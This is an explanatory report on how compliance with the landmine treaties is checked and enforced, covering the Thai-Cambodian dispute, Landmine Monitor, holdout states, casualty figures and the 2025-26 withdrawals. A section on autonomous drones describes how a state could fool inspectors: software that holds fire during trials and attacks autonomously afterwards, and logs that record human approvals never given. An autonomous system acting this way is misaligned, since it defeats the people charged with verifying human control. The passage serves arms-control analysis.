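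## How is compliance with the mine treaties checked, and could autonomous weapons be checked the same way?

Neither of the mine treaties has its own inspectorate. Under Amended Protocol II, governments file reports and hold a conference every year, and a government that suspects another of breaking the rules can do little more than consult it, directly or through the UN. The Mine Ban Treaty lets its members investigate each other, but they have been very reluctant to do so.

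### The argument over inspection

In April 1997 Germany invited governments to Bonn to discuss how to verify a mine ban, and 121 attended. Maslen and Herby report that the governments were divided. Some thought a ban would not work without detailed verification, while others saw it as a humanitarian agreement in which a clear rule against the weapon mattered most.

The first group had a model in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect that same month. Its permanent inspectors visit declared factories, and any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory.

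Mines are harder to inspect than chemical weapons. A small workshop can make them, and an army can keep thousands in an ordinary ammunition depot, so inspectors would have needed access to almost every military site in a country. Opponents of inspections feared that demanding this access would drive states away and cause the treaty, due for signature in December, to fail.

Under the compromise, each government reports on itself, other governments can question it, and a majority of them can send experts if they are not satisfied. A government could still keep mines secretly, but this was a reasonable risk to accept because secret mines have little military use. To stop an enemy, an army has to lay them in large numbers, and people then find them.

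### Reports, requests and penalties

Article 7 requires each state to submit a first report within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and an update by 30 April each year. Governments must list the mines they hold by type and quantity, the mines they have destroyed or kept for training, and the areas they know or suspect to be mined. They must also describe the mines they have made, including their size, fuze and metal content, so that deminers can recognise them.

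According to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, 114 of the 166 members at the time still had obligations to fulfil. Three more had yet to send the first report that would show which obligations applied to them. Two of the three had only just joined, but Tuvalu's report had been due since August 2012.

The main independent check on these reports is the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). It could not give an overall reporting rate for 2024 because the UN's online database developed faults in September 2025. It did find that 15 of the 38 states that keep fewer than 1,000 mines for training had no public report for 2024 by August 2025, which puts their reporting rate at about 60 per cent. The rate for other members may be quite different.

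Article 8 sets out what happens when one member suspects another:

1. The member sends a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the accused state has 28 days to answer.
2. If the answer is missing or unsatisfactory, the member can take the matter to the next yearly meeting. It can also propose a special meeting, which needs the support of a third of the members within 14 days.
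3. The meeting can authorise a fact-finding mission by a simple majority of those present and voting.
4. Up to nine experts can spend up to 14 days in the accused state, with no more than seven days at any one site.
5. After the experts report, the meeting can ask the state to correct the problem by a deadline.

The accused state has no veto, but it can restrict access to protect sensitive equipment. If it does, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in some other way. A special meeting is also hard to arrange. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, a summary by the British mine-clearance charity MAG, puts the membership at 162, so 54 governments, a third of the members, would have to support a meeting within two weeks.

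Article 9 of the Mine Ban Treaty leaves punishment to each member's own courts. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, more than 50 members have not passed adequate laws. Even where laws exist, a government has to investigate its own soldiers. In June 2025, Ukraine told the other members that it was still investigating reports that its forces had fired mines into the occupied city of Izium in 2022.

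### The first formal request

On 16 July 2025, three Thai soldiers on patrol near the Cambodian border stepped on a mine. A week later, a soldier lost a leg in another explosion, and four days of fighting between the two countries followed. Thailand accused Cambodia, also a treaty member, of laying new PMN-2 mines, a Soviet-designed type that Thailand said it had never stocked. Thailand sent the Secretary-General a request for clarification on 24 July, and Cambodia replied in October.

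Thailand (2025) told the Ottawa Convention members' yearly meeting in December 2025 that nobody had ever used Article 8 before. So the members had never sent a fact-finding mission in the treaty's first 26 years. Thailand's foreign minister called for an independent fact-finding mission at the same meeting, according to The Nation's *Thailand tells Ottawa Convention meeting that Cambodia violated landmine ban* (2025).

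Cambodia replied that the mines were old, that they lay on its own side of the border and that no independent body had investigated. The following February, its mine authority again denied laying new mines and pointed to contamination from past wars, according to AKP's *Cambodia Reaffirms Ottawa Convention Commitments Amid Reports of Anti-Personnel Mines Along Border* (2026).

The physical evidence favours Thailand. A British specialist who had worked in Cambodia told Reuters that the mines in the photographs had been in the ground for a few months at most. He said floods might expose an old mine but could not clean it and bury it neatly again. Thai troops also reported finding 18 mines, two in the ground and 16 in a sack, in a position that Cambodian forces had occupied. The general who runs Thailand's mine action centre cited regional observers' reports of seven incidents with freshly laid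 mines (Yamkaesorn, 2025).

But Thailand handled most of this evidence, which is a good reason to send outside experts. The treaty makes that awkward here because a mission can visit places under the accused state's jurisdiction or control, and the two countries disagree about where the border runs. Thailand itself told the meeting that the drafters had not planned for one member laying mines on another's territory.

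### Campaigners as verifiers

Governments were unwilling to investigate each other, so the campaign that had pressed for the ban took over much of the work of checking compliance. It set up Landmine Monitor in June 1998 and has published a report every year since 1999. More than a dozen researchers covered over 30 countries for the 2025 edition. A committee of five NGOs, including Human Rights Watch, reviews the text. The Monitor also compiles the standard yearly count of casualties, which was 6,929 for 2025.

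The researchers compare what governments report with whatever else they can find. They have read Indian procurement records for mine components and asked South Korea's defence ministry every year whether South Korean companies were making mines. The ministry answered until 2025, when it did not. By then a researcher had seen a South Korean company displaying an artillery-delivered mine at an arms fair. Neither country belongs to the treaty, so neither government had to report any of this.

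The method can also cast doubt on a member state's own report. Ukraine stated in its report for 2024 that it did not produce anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor compared this with social media posts in which Ukrainian groups raised money to 3D-print 10,000 such mines for drones to drop. Ukraine also listed no American mines in the report, although the United States had announced two shipments before the end of the year. They may not have arrived by then, but a Ukrainian unit was showing off American mines in late January 2025.

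The Monitor describes itself as "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime". It relies on public information and does not send researchers into war zones. It could not confirm where the mines in the Ukrainian videos landed, and in the Sahel it often could not tell whether a victim had set off the bomb. It also makes mistakes. In the 2025 edition, the text lists Oman among the countries that have never used up any of their training mines, but a table shows Oman used up 30 in 2024.

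Its independence is also open to question, because it belongs to a campaign and takes money from several governments whose conduct it assesses. This would be a bigger concern if it were lenient with the campaign's allies, but it has criticised Ukraine's conduct at length while Ukraine was fighting off an invasion.

### Stocks that outlived their deadlines

Four countries with large stocks missed the treaty's four-year deadline for destroying them:

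| State | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 1 March 2008 | Finished in April 2017, nine years late |
| Greece | 1 March 2008 | 261,347 mines left at the end of 2024 |
| Türkiye | 1 March 2008 | Finished in June 2011, three years late |
| Ukraine | 1 June 2010 | 3,364,433 mines left, according to its report for 2024 |

Belarus and Ukraine inherited millions of Soviet PFM mines, small plastic "butterfly" mines filled with liquid explosive. These mines are dangerous to take apart and give off toxic fumes when burned. Belarus was able to destroy its stock only after the European Union paid for a special plant.

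Greece had fewer excuses, since most of its mines were ordinary ones, but in October 2014 an explosion killed 15 people at a Bulgarian plant that was dismantling Greek mines. Greece later hired a Croatian company and sent it about 106,000 mines in 2024. Work stopped at the start of 2025 while the company improved its facilities.

In these cases the reporting system worked, in that everyone knew about the violation and roughly how large it was, but the other members could do little except ask about progress every year. The delay mattered greatly in Ukraine, which still had more than three million PFM mines when Russia invaded in 2022. Ukrainian forces are accused of firing mines of this type into Izium. Ukraine has declared the same total since 2020 and admits that it cannot recount the mines until Russian forces leave.

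### Yemen's admission

In 2011, during the uprising against Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, Republican Guard troops laid mines around their camps at Bani Jarmooz, near the capital. Journalists and campaigners reported that civilians were stepping on them. In November 2013 the government, by then under a new president, acknowledged a violation of the treaty and promised an investigation.

Houthi forces seized the capital in September 2014, before anyone had stood trial, and went on to lay mines on a much larger scale. Yemen had declared in 2002 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile, so either that declaration was incomplete or the mines used in 2011 came from somewhere else. An inspection of its depots in 2002 might have shown which, but instead the mines were discovered because they hurt people.

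### Mines kept for training

Several governments at Oslo understood the treaty's allowance for training and research to mean one or two thousand mines per country. By the latest count, 62 members were keeping about 110,000 mines in total. Finland had the most, with 15,509, followed by Bangladesh with 12,050.

Countries that keep live mines for training should use them up over time. Finland used 82 in 2024, and at that rate its stock would last almost 190 years. Bangladesh last reported using any in 2013 and Yemen in 2008, while Burundi, Cabo Verde and Togo have never reported using one. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines argues that mines kept unused for years amount to a stockpile, which the treaty forbids. The campaign was especially concerned about Finland, which was about to leave the treaty and intended to lay mines along its border with Russia.

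Some of the figures are too old to rely on. Djibouti's dates from 2004, and those of Kenya, Tanzania, Namibia and Venezuela date from 2007 to 2011. Sri Lanka's figures are recent but inconsistent. It reported 7,339 mines for 2023 and said it used 2,304 in 2024, which should have left 5,035, but it declared 6,121 at the end of that year. It may have acquired more without reporting them.

In November 2024 the members agreed that if a state gives no information on its retained mines for two years running, the treaty's president will contact it and offer help. This might produce more reports, but nobody will check them by counting the mines.

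### What a mine leaves behind

Checking compliance with the mine ban has depended much more on finding mines after soldiers have laid them than on inspecting depots. An unexploded mine has a recognisable design and often bears its date of manufacture. An explosion leaves a crater, fragments and a victim with injuries that war surgeons recognise, typically a shattered foot or lower leg.

The type of mine can also help show who laid it. Deminers in Ukraine have found PMN-4 mines, which Russia makes and Ukraine has never stocked. Although nobody verifies a government's yearly reports, they help investigators by listing the types it admits to having.

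Some mines present nearly the same problem as a drone that can attack with or without a pilot's approval. Russia's MON-50, for example, is legal under the treaty until soldiers attach a tripwire. Finding one in a depot therefore doesn't show how it will be used, but finding one in a field with a wire stretched across a path is strong evidence that it was set up in a way the treaty bans.

The same drone can wait for a pilot to approve a target or attack whatever its classifier picks out, and the difference may be a few lines of software. The crater and the wounds would be identical in both cases. Technicians could install the autonomous version the day after an inspection and remove it before the next one. A country that has destroyed three million mines needs years to replace them, but one that has promised to keep humans in control of its drones could break that promise across its whole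 fleet with a software update.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that arms inspection has always relied on physical measurements that experts can check. For example, inspectors told a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside by measuring the neutrons each gave off. According to the paper, AI has no equivalent because methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence.

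That is a serious obstacle if inspectors want to know how a complex system will behave. It matters less for a simple weapon, where the main question is whether the firing circuit needs a signal from a person. An engineer with full access could probably answer that without understanding the classifier. It is harder to make sure that the weapon the army later uses is the same as the one the engineer examined.

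### Four ways to check a drone

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies record what the operator saw and did before each strike. The army would keep the recording secret but compute a short code from it, which would no longer match if anyone altered the recording. If another government questioned the strike, the army would have to produce the recording, and inspectors could check it against the code.

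This would make it difficult to rewrite the record after an embarrassing strike. But the code only shows that nobody has changed the recording since it was made. If the army controls the logging software, it can make it record an approval that no human gave. It could also leave out a strike and deny that the drone was its own.

Foreign experts could watch a weapon in trials to see whether it ever fires without an operator's command. But a drone could be programmed to wait for commands during a trial and fire without them afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated emissions tests in a similar way. For years they contained software that recognised an official test and reduced pollution until it was over. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

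Inspectors could take a fingerprint of the tested software and compare it with the software on drones picked at random from military units. That would be a much stronger check, but it would require the kind of access that governments refused to grant for mines in 1997. Armies also update drone software often to overcome jamming, so the approved version might be out of date within weeks.

Investigating incidents comes closest to how people have enforced the mine ban. After a suspicious strike, investigators would collect wreckage, video and radio recordings. A surviving processor could show that the drone was able to recognise targets. If jamming had cut every radio link when the drone struck, that would suggest nobody was controlling it.

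A drone's wreckage would not show that nobody had chosen the target. Some drones let a pilot select a vehicle and then fly the last few hundred metres on their own, which would leave much the same traces as an attack with no human choice. Others receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, so the absence of a radio would not prove that a drone had no pilot. The explosion may also destroy the memory chip that could show whether a person selected the target. The Thai case suggests that a government would deny a charge based on weaker evidence, since Cambodia still denies laying mines even though intact ones have been presented as evidence.

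**Limits on visible hardware.** A treaty could restrict things that inspectors can see, count or weigh, such as the number of drones a launcher holds or the size of their warheads. It could also require a physical switch that disconnects the explosive until an operator's signal arrives. The Convention on Cluster Munitions already sets limits on the number and weight of submunitions. Anyone can check these by counting and weighing, but can't check in the same way whether each submunition is designed to engage a single target.

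It is hard to tell from a drone's hardware whether a person or its software decides to attack. A drone with a radio receiver can attack without using it, and the processor that recognises targets may also help the drone navigate. A rule that excluded every drone that could attack on its own would also exclude many that pilots control, which armies now depend on. Limits on numbers and warheads avoid this problem because they apply however the drone is controlled. They would restrict how much damage autonomous drones could do, but would not show whether a person had approved any particular strike.

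## Which states stayed out, and what did the ban change?

Thirty states have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. They include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which own most of the world's remaining anti-personnel mines. Supporters of the treaty have long argued that it still influenced non-members by making these mines shameful to sell or use.

### The main holdouts

The entries on production and use below follow the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which looked for new mine use between mid-2024 and October 2025. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the next edition of the campaign's report found the same four states outside the ban laying mines.

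| State | Main reason for staying out | Production | Recent use by its forces | In Amended Protocol II? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Defence of South Korea | Stopped | None found | Yes |
| Russia | Long borders, no good substitute | Active | Extensive, in Ukraine | Yes |
| China | Long land borders | Listed | None found | Yes |
| India | Border defence | Active | None found | Yes |
| Pakistan | Border defence | Listed | None found | Yes |
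| South Korea | Threat from the North | Active | None found | Yes |
| North Korea | Little public explanation | Listed | On its borders with South Korea and China | No |
| Israel | Threats on its borders | Stopped | None found | Yes |
| Iran | Security needs; objects that states negotiated the treaty outside the UN | Listed | Reported near Afghanistan and Pakistan | No |
| Myanmar | Protecting outposts and infrastructure | Active | Every year since 1999 | No |

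"Listed" means that the campaign counts a state as a producer because it has not promised to stop for good, though it has no known current production. The campaign counts twelve states as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing mines now. Singapore is still included, although its only known manufacturer said in 2015 that it had left the business.

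Few of the states that stayed out publish the size of their stocks. Older outside estimates put Russia's stock at about 26 million anti-personnel mines, far more than any other country's, and those of China, India, Pakistan and the United States at several million each.

India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea told the UN in November 2024 that they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their particular security needs. Cuba and Egypt gave the same explanation. Singapore argued that states have a right to arm themselves for legitimate self-defence, so a blanket ban might be counterproductive.

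Myanmar's armed forces were unusually frank about their use of mines. In 2019 a defence official told the campaign's researchers that soldiers lay mines around their positions when they are few and under attack, and around infrastructure such as microwave towers. The official said the soldiers warn nearby villages.

North Korea has used mines to defend against an invasion from the south and, reportedly, to stop defectors and smugglers from crossing the Chinese border. East Germany's fence devices were likewise meant to stop people leaving. In 2024, North Korean soldiers kept laying mines in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas even after several exploded and injured some of them.

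The reports from Iran are less certain. A local human rights group says the Revolutionary Guards lay mines in the south-eastern province of Sistan-Baluchistan without marking them. Victims have included farmers and people carrying fuel across the border. They were hurt in places they used regularly, which suggests the mines were new, but it is hard to establish when they were laid.

### American policy from 1992 to 2024

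The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty. In May 1996 President Clinton announced that American forces would keep self-destructing anti-personnel mines but give up long-lived ones, except in Korea. After he refused to sign the treaty in 1997, his administration said the country would join by 2006 if the Pentagon had found suitable alternatives.

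George W. Bush's administration dropped that aim in February 2004. Its new policy restricted mines according to how long they stayed live, whereas the treaty bans mines designed to be set off by a person. After 2010, American forces would use no long-lived mines of any kind, including anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows. But they could keep using self-destructing anti-personnel mines anywhere.

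Barack Obama's administration moved closer to the treaty in 2014 by saying that the United States would no longer produce or acquire anti-personnel mines and would use them only on the Korean Peninsula. In January 2020, Donald Trump's administration removed both limits and allowed commanders to use self-destructing mines elsewhere in exceptional circumstances. Joe Biden's administration restored the limits in June 2022. It also promised not to export anti-personnel mines and not to help anyone outside Korea do what the treaty forbids.

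On 20 November 2024 the same administration announced that it was sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and on 2 December it announced another shipment. It did not disclose the types or quantities, but the shipments included artillery shells that each scatter 36 small mines. American officials stressed that the mines run on batteries and become inert when the batteries run down.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines concluded that the shipments contradicted the 2022 policy. The policy is hard to read any other way, since it made an exception only for Korea, and the treaty forbids its members, which included Ukraine, to acquire such mines. However, the shipments were probably lawful under Amended Protocol II. Ukraine is a party to the protocol, and American designers had built their scatterable mines to meet limits like the ones it sets.

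From 2004 onwards, all these administrations kept the promise to give up long-lived mines. They disagreed about where American forces could use self-destructing mines, whether factories could make them and whether allies could have them. The United States had argued for self-destructing mines during the Geneva negotiations of 1995–96, and it never fully abandoned that position. Most of the changes were easy to reverse because they were presidential policies that needed no vote in Congress.

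### Did the ban bind states that never joined?

The best evidence that the ban had an effect comes from production and trade. More than 50 states have made anti-personnel mines at some time, and as many as 40 have stopped, including four that stayed out of the ban: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. Several other states that stayed out, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and South Korea, announced limits on exports, and the open trade in these mines almost disappeared.

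The treaty did not cause all of this, because some of it came first. The American export moratorium began in the same month that campaigners founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. It is more plausible that public disgust with mines produced both the early export limits and the treaty, and that the treaty then made the limits harder to drop. The limits have recently weakened. The United States has shipped mines to Ukraine, and Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that Iran has advertised anti-personnel mines for export.

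Votes at the UN are weaker evidence. Every year the General Assembly passes a resolution urging all states to join the treaty. Support rose from 142 votes in 1997 to 173 in 2024, when 14 states abstained and only Russia voted against. More than a dozen countries joined the treaty after repeatedly supporting the resolution, so for some the vote was a step towards membership. But a state can vote in favour without changing what it does. Myanmar has voted in favour since 2022 while its army has laid more and more mines, although the ambassador casting the vote represented the civilian government that the army had overthrown.

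The United States has also spent heavily on mine clearance and related work. In 2024 it was one of the three largest donors, along with Germany and the European Union.

Not all the states that stayed out of the ban stopped using mines. Global Rift writes that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided them. The United States did, fighting long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq without laying minefields, although it had millions of mines and was not bound by the ban. Myanmar did not avoid them. India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their shared border during a military stand-off in 2001–02, and Russia used mines in Chechnya after the treaty took effect. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2014.

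The American example may also have another explanation. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American troops spent years patrolling roads and moving among civilians, and minefields would mostly have got in their way. An army with no scruples about mines might also have avoided using them. A better test would be a state outside the ban fighting a long war over fixed front lines, where mines are most useful.

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russian forces have used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine there, some of them manufactured as recently as 2021. The invasion has left Ukraine contaminated with mines and other explosives, in what the International Campaign to Ban Landmines calls the most widespread use of anti-personnel mines in decades. Russian soldiers have posted videos of themselves preparing mines for drones to drop, which suggests they expected little disapproval from the people whose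 opinion mattered to them.

Myanmar's army has used mines more since it seized power in 2021. Armed groups captured Myanmar-made mines from the army every month between January 2022 and August 2025, in nearly every part of the country. Soldiers have forced villagers to walk ahead of them through mined areas, and reportedly killed five people this way in September 2025. In January 2024, soldiers reportedly demanded about $700 from a farmer whose cow had stepped on a mine, and butchered the cow when the farmer could not pay.

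At least 46 countries besides Ukraine have condemned Russia's use of anti-personnel mines or expressed concern about it. They include South Korea and the United States, which have kept the right to use such mines themselves. So the ban has affected what governments say about other countries' mines, but American shipments of mines to Ukraine show that such criticism can do little to constrain their own decisions.

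Treaty members respond differently from non-members when accused of using mines. Ukraine promised to investigate and Cambodia denied the charge, whereas an official from Myanmar explained why the army needed mines. A government that denies using mines may still be using them, but it has to hide them, limit them or find excuses. The ban seems to have put much more of this pressure on its members than on Russia or Myanmar, neither of which has joined.

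### Did the holdouts obey the weaker rules?

John Lewis proposed Amended Protocol II as a model for regulating autonomous weapons in the Yale Law Journal in 2015. He argued that states outside the ban had largely obeyed the protocol. If so, technical rules might regulate the armies that matter most better than a ban would, since those armies had accepted the rules but refused a ban.

His claim can apply only to holdouts that joined the protocol. Iran, Myanmar and North Korea did not, so their recent use of mines is not evidence against the claim. Seven of the ten states in the table joined, and of those seven, the campaign has recently found only Russia's forces laying anti-personnel mines.

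Six of the seven have had little occasion to break the rules, which makes the record less impressive than it sounds. A state that lays no mines has no minefield to fence, and its behaviour doesn't show whether it decided against mines because of the protocol, because of the ban or because it had no use for them. The protocol also has no inspectors, so there is little independent evidence about how well India and Pakistan marked and monitored their border minefields in 2001–02, where civilians were among the casualties.

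Russia's conduct since 2022 is much more informative, and it appears to break several of the protocol's main rules:

- **Attacks on civilians.** Human Rights Watch verified footage from Russian military-affiliated channels of drones dropping PFM-1 "butterfly" mines in residential parts of Kherson, where they injured several people. One resident said that some of the mines arrived in plastic bags, possibly as a disguise.
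- **Active life.** Anti-personnel mines dropped from aircraft must destroy themselves or become inert. Russian engineers have used drones to drop PMN-4s, which are ordinary pressure mines that soldiers usually bury by hand. Unless the engineers added a self-destruct mechanism, each of those mines broke the rule wherever it landed.

In November 2024, Ukraine and 45 other delegations told a meeting of the CCW's parties that they were gravely concerned about reports that Russia was violating the convention and its protocols.

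Lewis's claim may have been reasonable when he wrote it, seven years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but it now looks too generous. The protocol's rules seem to have held mainly where armies did not want to lay many mines, and they failed in the largest war that any of these holdouts has fought since accepting them. Russia's conduct does not prove that a ban would have worked better, because Russia would not have joined one. Ukraine did join the ban, and there is considerable evidence that its forces have also used anti-personnel mines, though the scale is unknown.

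### Armed groups and improvised mines

Improvised mines caused 2,077 recorded casualties in 2024, more than the 1,540 caused by factory-made anti-personnel mines, according to Landmine Monitor. Armed groups, rather than Russia or Myanmar's army, make most of the improvised mines. These groups used anti-personnel mines in 13 countries between mid-2024 and October 2025, ten of which were members of the treaty.

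Only governments can apply the treaty to such groups, and they often do not control the territory where the groups operate. Colombia has been a member since 2000 and recorded 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024, 13 per cent more than the year before. It attributed 708 of them to factions of the FARC guerrilla army that rejected the 2016 peace agreement or later abandoned it. It recorded another 788 in the first seven months of 2025.

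At least 70 armed groups have promised since 1997 to stop using anti-personnel mines, 48 of them by signing a pledge drawn up by Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that negotiates with such groups. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines found no new promises between January 2024 and October 2025. It is hard to know how many of the earlier promises still hold, because groups split, disband or join governments. In Myanmar, eight ethnic armed groups agreed to stop planting mines as part of a ceasefire in 2015, but that commitment seems to have lapsed after the coup.

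Some groups have even made money from minefields. After the Arakan Army captured Myanmar's border with Bangladesh in 2024, it opened paths through the minefields and charged people to use them. A woman travelling for medical treatment said she and her brother each paid 10,000 kyats, a little under five dollars, and that soldiers then showed them the safe route.

Armed groups may have turned to improvised mines partly because the ban cut off their supply of factory-made ones. But many would probably have made their own anyway, since a pressure plate, a battery and some explosive are cheap and easy to obtain. Improvised mines are at least as dangerous to civilians as factory-made ones, because their makers rarely fit anything that limits how long the mines stay active, and other people seldom have a record of where they are.

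### Stockpiles and clearance

The treaty's clearest achievement is the destruction of stockpiles. Landmine Monitor counts more than 55 million anti-personnel mines destroyed by 94 states. The figure comes mostly from governments' own reports, and some of these mines were so old that no army would have used them. Still, nobody can lay them, sell them or loot them when a government falls.

Ukraine's experience suggests that destroying stockpiles matters, but that a determined army can work around it. Ukraine destroyed more than 3.4 million anti-personnel mines between 1999 and 2020, including all its POM-2s, a Soviet-designed type that throws out tripwires after landing. In a May 2025 video, a Ukrainian soldier demonstrated a 3D-printed copy that drones can drop. Another video, from March 2024, advertised simple pressure mines for about $2.50 each in orders of a thousand. Destroying the stockpile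 meant that Ukrainian units had to make replacements in small workshops during a war, but it did not prevent them from doing so.

Clearance has been slower. According to Global Rift, 32 members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026. The same article says that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, but the 57 includes three territories that are not states, so the number of states was 54. The newest count, reported by MAG, is at least 65 states and other areas. It includes places where contamination is only suspected, so it is unclear how much of the apparent rise since 2024 is real.

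In 2014 the members set a goal of finishing mine clearance by 2025. Only five finished in the following decade. Of the 32 that still had deadlines to meet, 26 had been working for 20 years or more. Nine of the 32 either released no land in 2024 or did not report any.

Members released about 1,115 square kilometres in 2024, roughly the area of Hong Kong. Surveyors cleared 80 per cent of this from the list of suspected land by studying records and talking to local people, without searching the ground. This work is useful because farmers cannot plant fields that everyone believes are mined, but it makes the area released a poor measure of how many mines deminers removed. A better measure is the number of mines they destroyed, which was at least 105,640 in members' territory in 2024. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports 115,000 mines destroyed and 163 square kilometres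 of land cleared in 2025.

International funding for mine action has shifted toward countries at war. Ukraine received a third of it in 2024, while Chad, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Niger received little or nothing, even though all four are treaty members that promised to clear their land.

### What the casualty figures can show

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report, lists at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured. About 84 per cent of the casualties were civilians, and half of those were children.

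The yearly total was about 9,000 in 1999, when systematic counting began. It fell below 4,000 in 2013, then more than doubled by 2016 as wars spread in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. It fell again after 2020, to below 5,000 in 2022, then rose to 6,279 in 2024 and again to the latest figure.

The treaty probably caused some of the long fall in casualties before 2013, because clearance removes mines that would otherwise hurt people. But several large wars also ended in those years, including those in Angola and Sri Lanka, and casualties would have fallen after them in any case. To measure how much the treaty contributed to the fall, or its recent troubles to the rise since 2022, researchers would need to know how many mines armies would have laid otherwise.

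The total number of casualties can be misleading, as it was in 2025. Myanmar and Syria, both outside the treaty, accounted for just over half of all casualties that year. Syria accounted for about nine-tenths of the global increase, with casualties rising from 1,015 in 2024 to 1,602 in 2025. Headlines blamed the increase on Myanmar's civil war, but Myanmar's casualties fell from 2,029 to 1,891, though that was still the highest total of any country.

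After the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, large numbers of people in Syria went home to places that still had mines and unexploded shells. Casualties rose because of these returns, not because anyone had started laying more mines. ABC News quotes Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-wrote the report, as calling Syria "a post-war crisis". Casualties can therefore rise when a war ends and people return, even if they were low during the war because everyone had fled.

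The totals also depend on the sources and what is counted. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026), published in June, listed only 745 casualties in Myanmar because the researchers' only source at that point was the UN children's agency. After they added other sources, the figure was two and a half times as high. For Nigeria, the researchers counted 296 casualties from news and conflict data, while the government reported 577. Neither figure is clearly right. The researchers' figure is a deliberate minimum, while UN data matching the government's total suggest that a third of the incidents involved air strikes and artillery fire, which the researchers would exclude.

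Better reporting can therefore make the problem appear to be getting worse. The problem can also appear to ease if fighting keeps researchers out or a government stops publishing its records.

The total is hard to interpret, mainly because it covers much more than the weapons the treaty bans. It includes casualties from anti-vehicle mines, unexploded shells and the remains of cluster munitions. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused about a quarter of the casualties recorded in 2024. Even if every army had obeyed the treaty since 1999, other explosives and armed groups' improvised mines would still have hurt thousands of people that year.

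The separate count of casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines is more useful. These casualties tripled between 2020 and 2024, to the highest number since 2011. This rise is what one would expect when armies return to using the weapon, and it fits the other evidence from Myanmar and Ukraine. However, the count does not directly measure new use, because some victims stepped on mines laid decades earlier, and investigators often cannot identify what exploded.

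## Why did five states leave the ban in 2025 and 2026?

On 27 December 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became the first states to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia and belong to NATO, and all gave the danger from Russia as their reason. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

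Before leaving the mine ban, Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It gave notice in September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect in March 2025. In *Anti-personnel mines*, ICRC lawyers Droege and Brehm (2025) called that withdrawal unprecedented and warned that several governments were openly questioning the mine ban as well.

Later that month, the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban. Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April. Latvia's parliament was the first to vote to leave, according to Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*. Poland's lower house approved the exit by 413 votes to 15, with three abstentions, as Bereziuk reported in *Poland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*.

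| State | Joined | Parliament approved exit | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | Mid-April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | By late May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 4 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | June 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

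### How Article 20 works

Article 20 gives every member the right to leave. The departing state must notify the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and give a "full explanation" of its reasons. Nobody has to accept the explanation. Finland's explanation, which the United Nations circulated as *Finland* (2025), was one paragraph long.

Under the rule agreed at Oslo, a state's withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the state is at war at that point, when the war ends. The rule applies equally to a country that started a war and one defending itself against an invasion.

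*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a paper for a defence think tank in Tallinn, concludes that the five states left while they still lawfully could. A state that is at war when its notice period ends must obey the ban until the war is over. Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, but if Russia had attacked it in November and the fighting had continued past 27 December, it would have been bound for the rest of the war. Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland did not give this as a reason in their notices, but it is a plausible one, because they could see that Ukraine could not lawfully leave during its war.

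### What the mines are supposed to do

Lithuania made the most detailed military case for leaving. In its notice, circulated as the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), it argued that anti-personnel mines, combined with other mines, barriers and weapons, would restrict an invader's movements and put psychological pressure on enemy troops. It also pointed out that treaty membership had not protected Ukraine from Russian mines. Latvia maintained in its notice, the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025), that no alternative could replace anti-personnel mines.

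Poland complained that the ban was unfair, arguing in its notice, the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), that hostile states might exploit the advantage created by "our legal and moral restraint". It also named Belarus alongside Russia as a threat, although Belarus still belongs to the mine ban and has destroyed its stockpile.

The Baltic states are building a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders with Russia and Belarus. Delval and Rogers argue that mines could slow an attacker there and push it into areas that artillery and drones can hit. Their main example is the line Russia built in southern Ukraine before Ukraine's 2023 offensive. It ran for more than 800 kilometres, with trenches, obstacles and dense minefields, and played a significant part in stopping that offensive.

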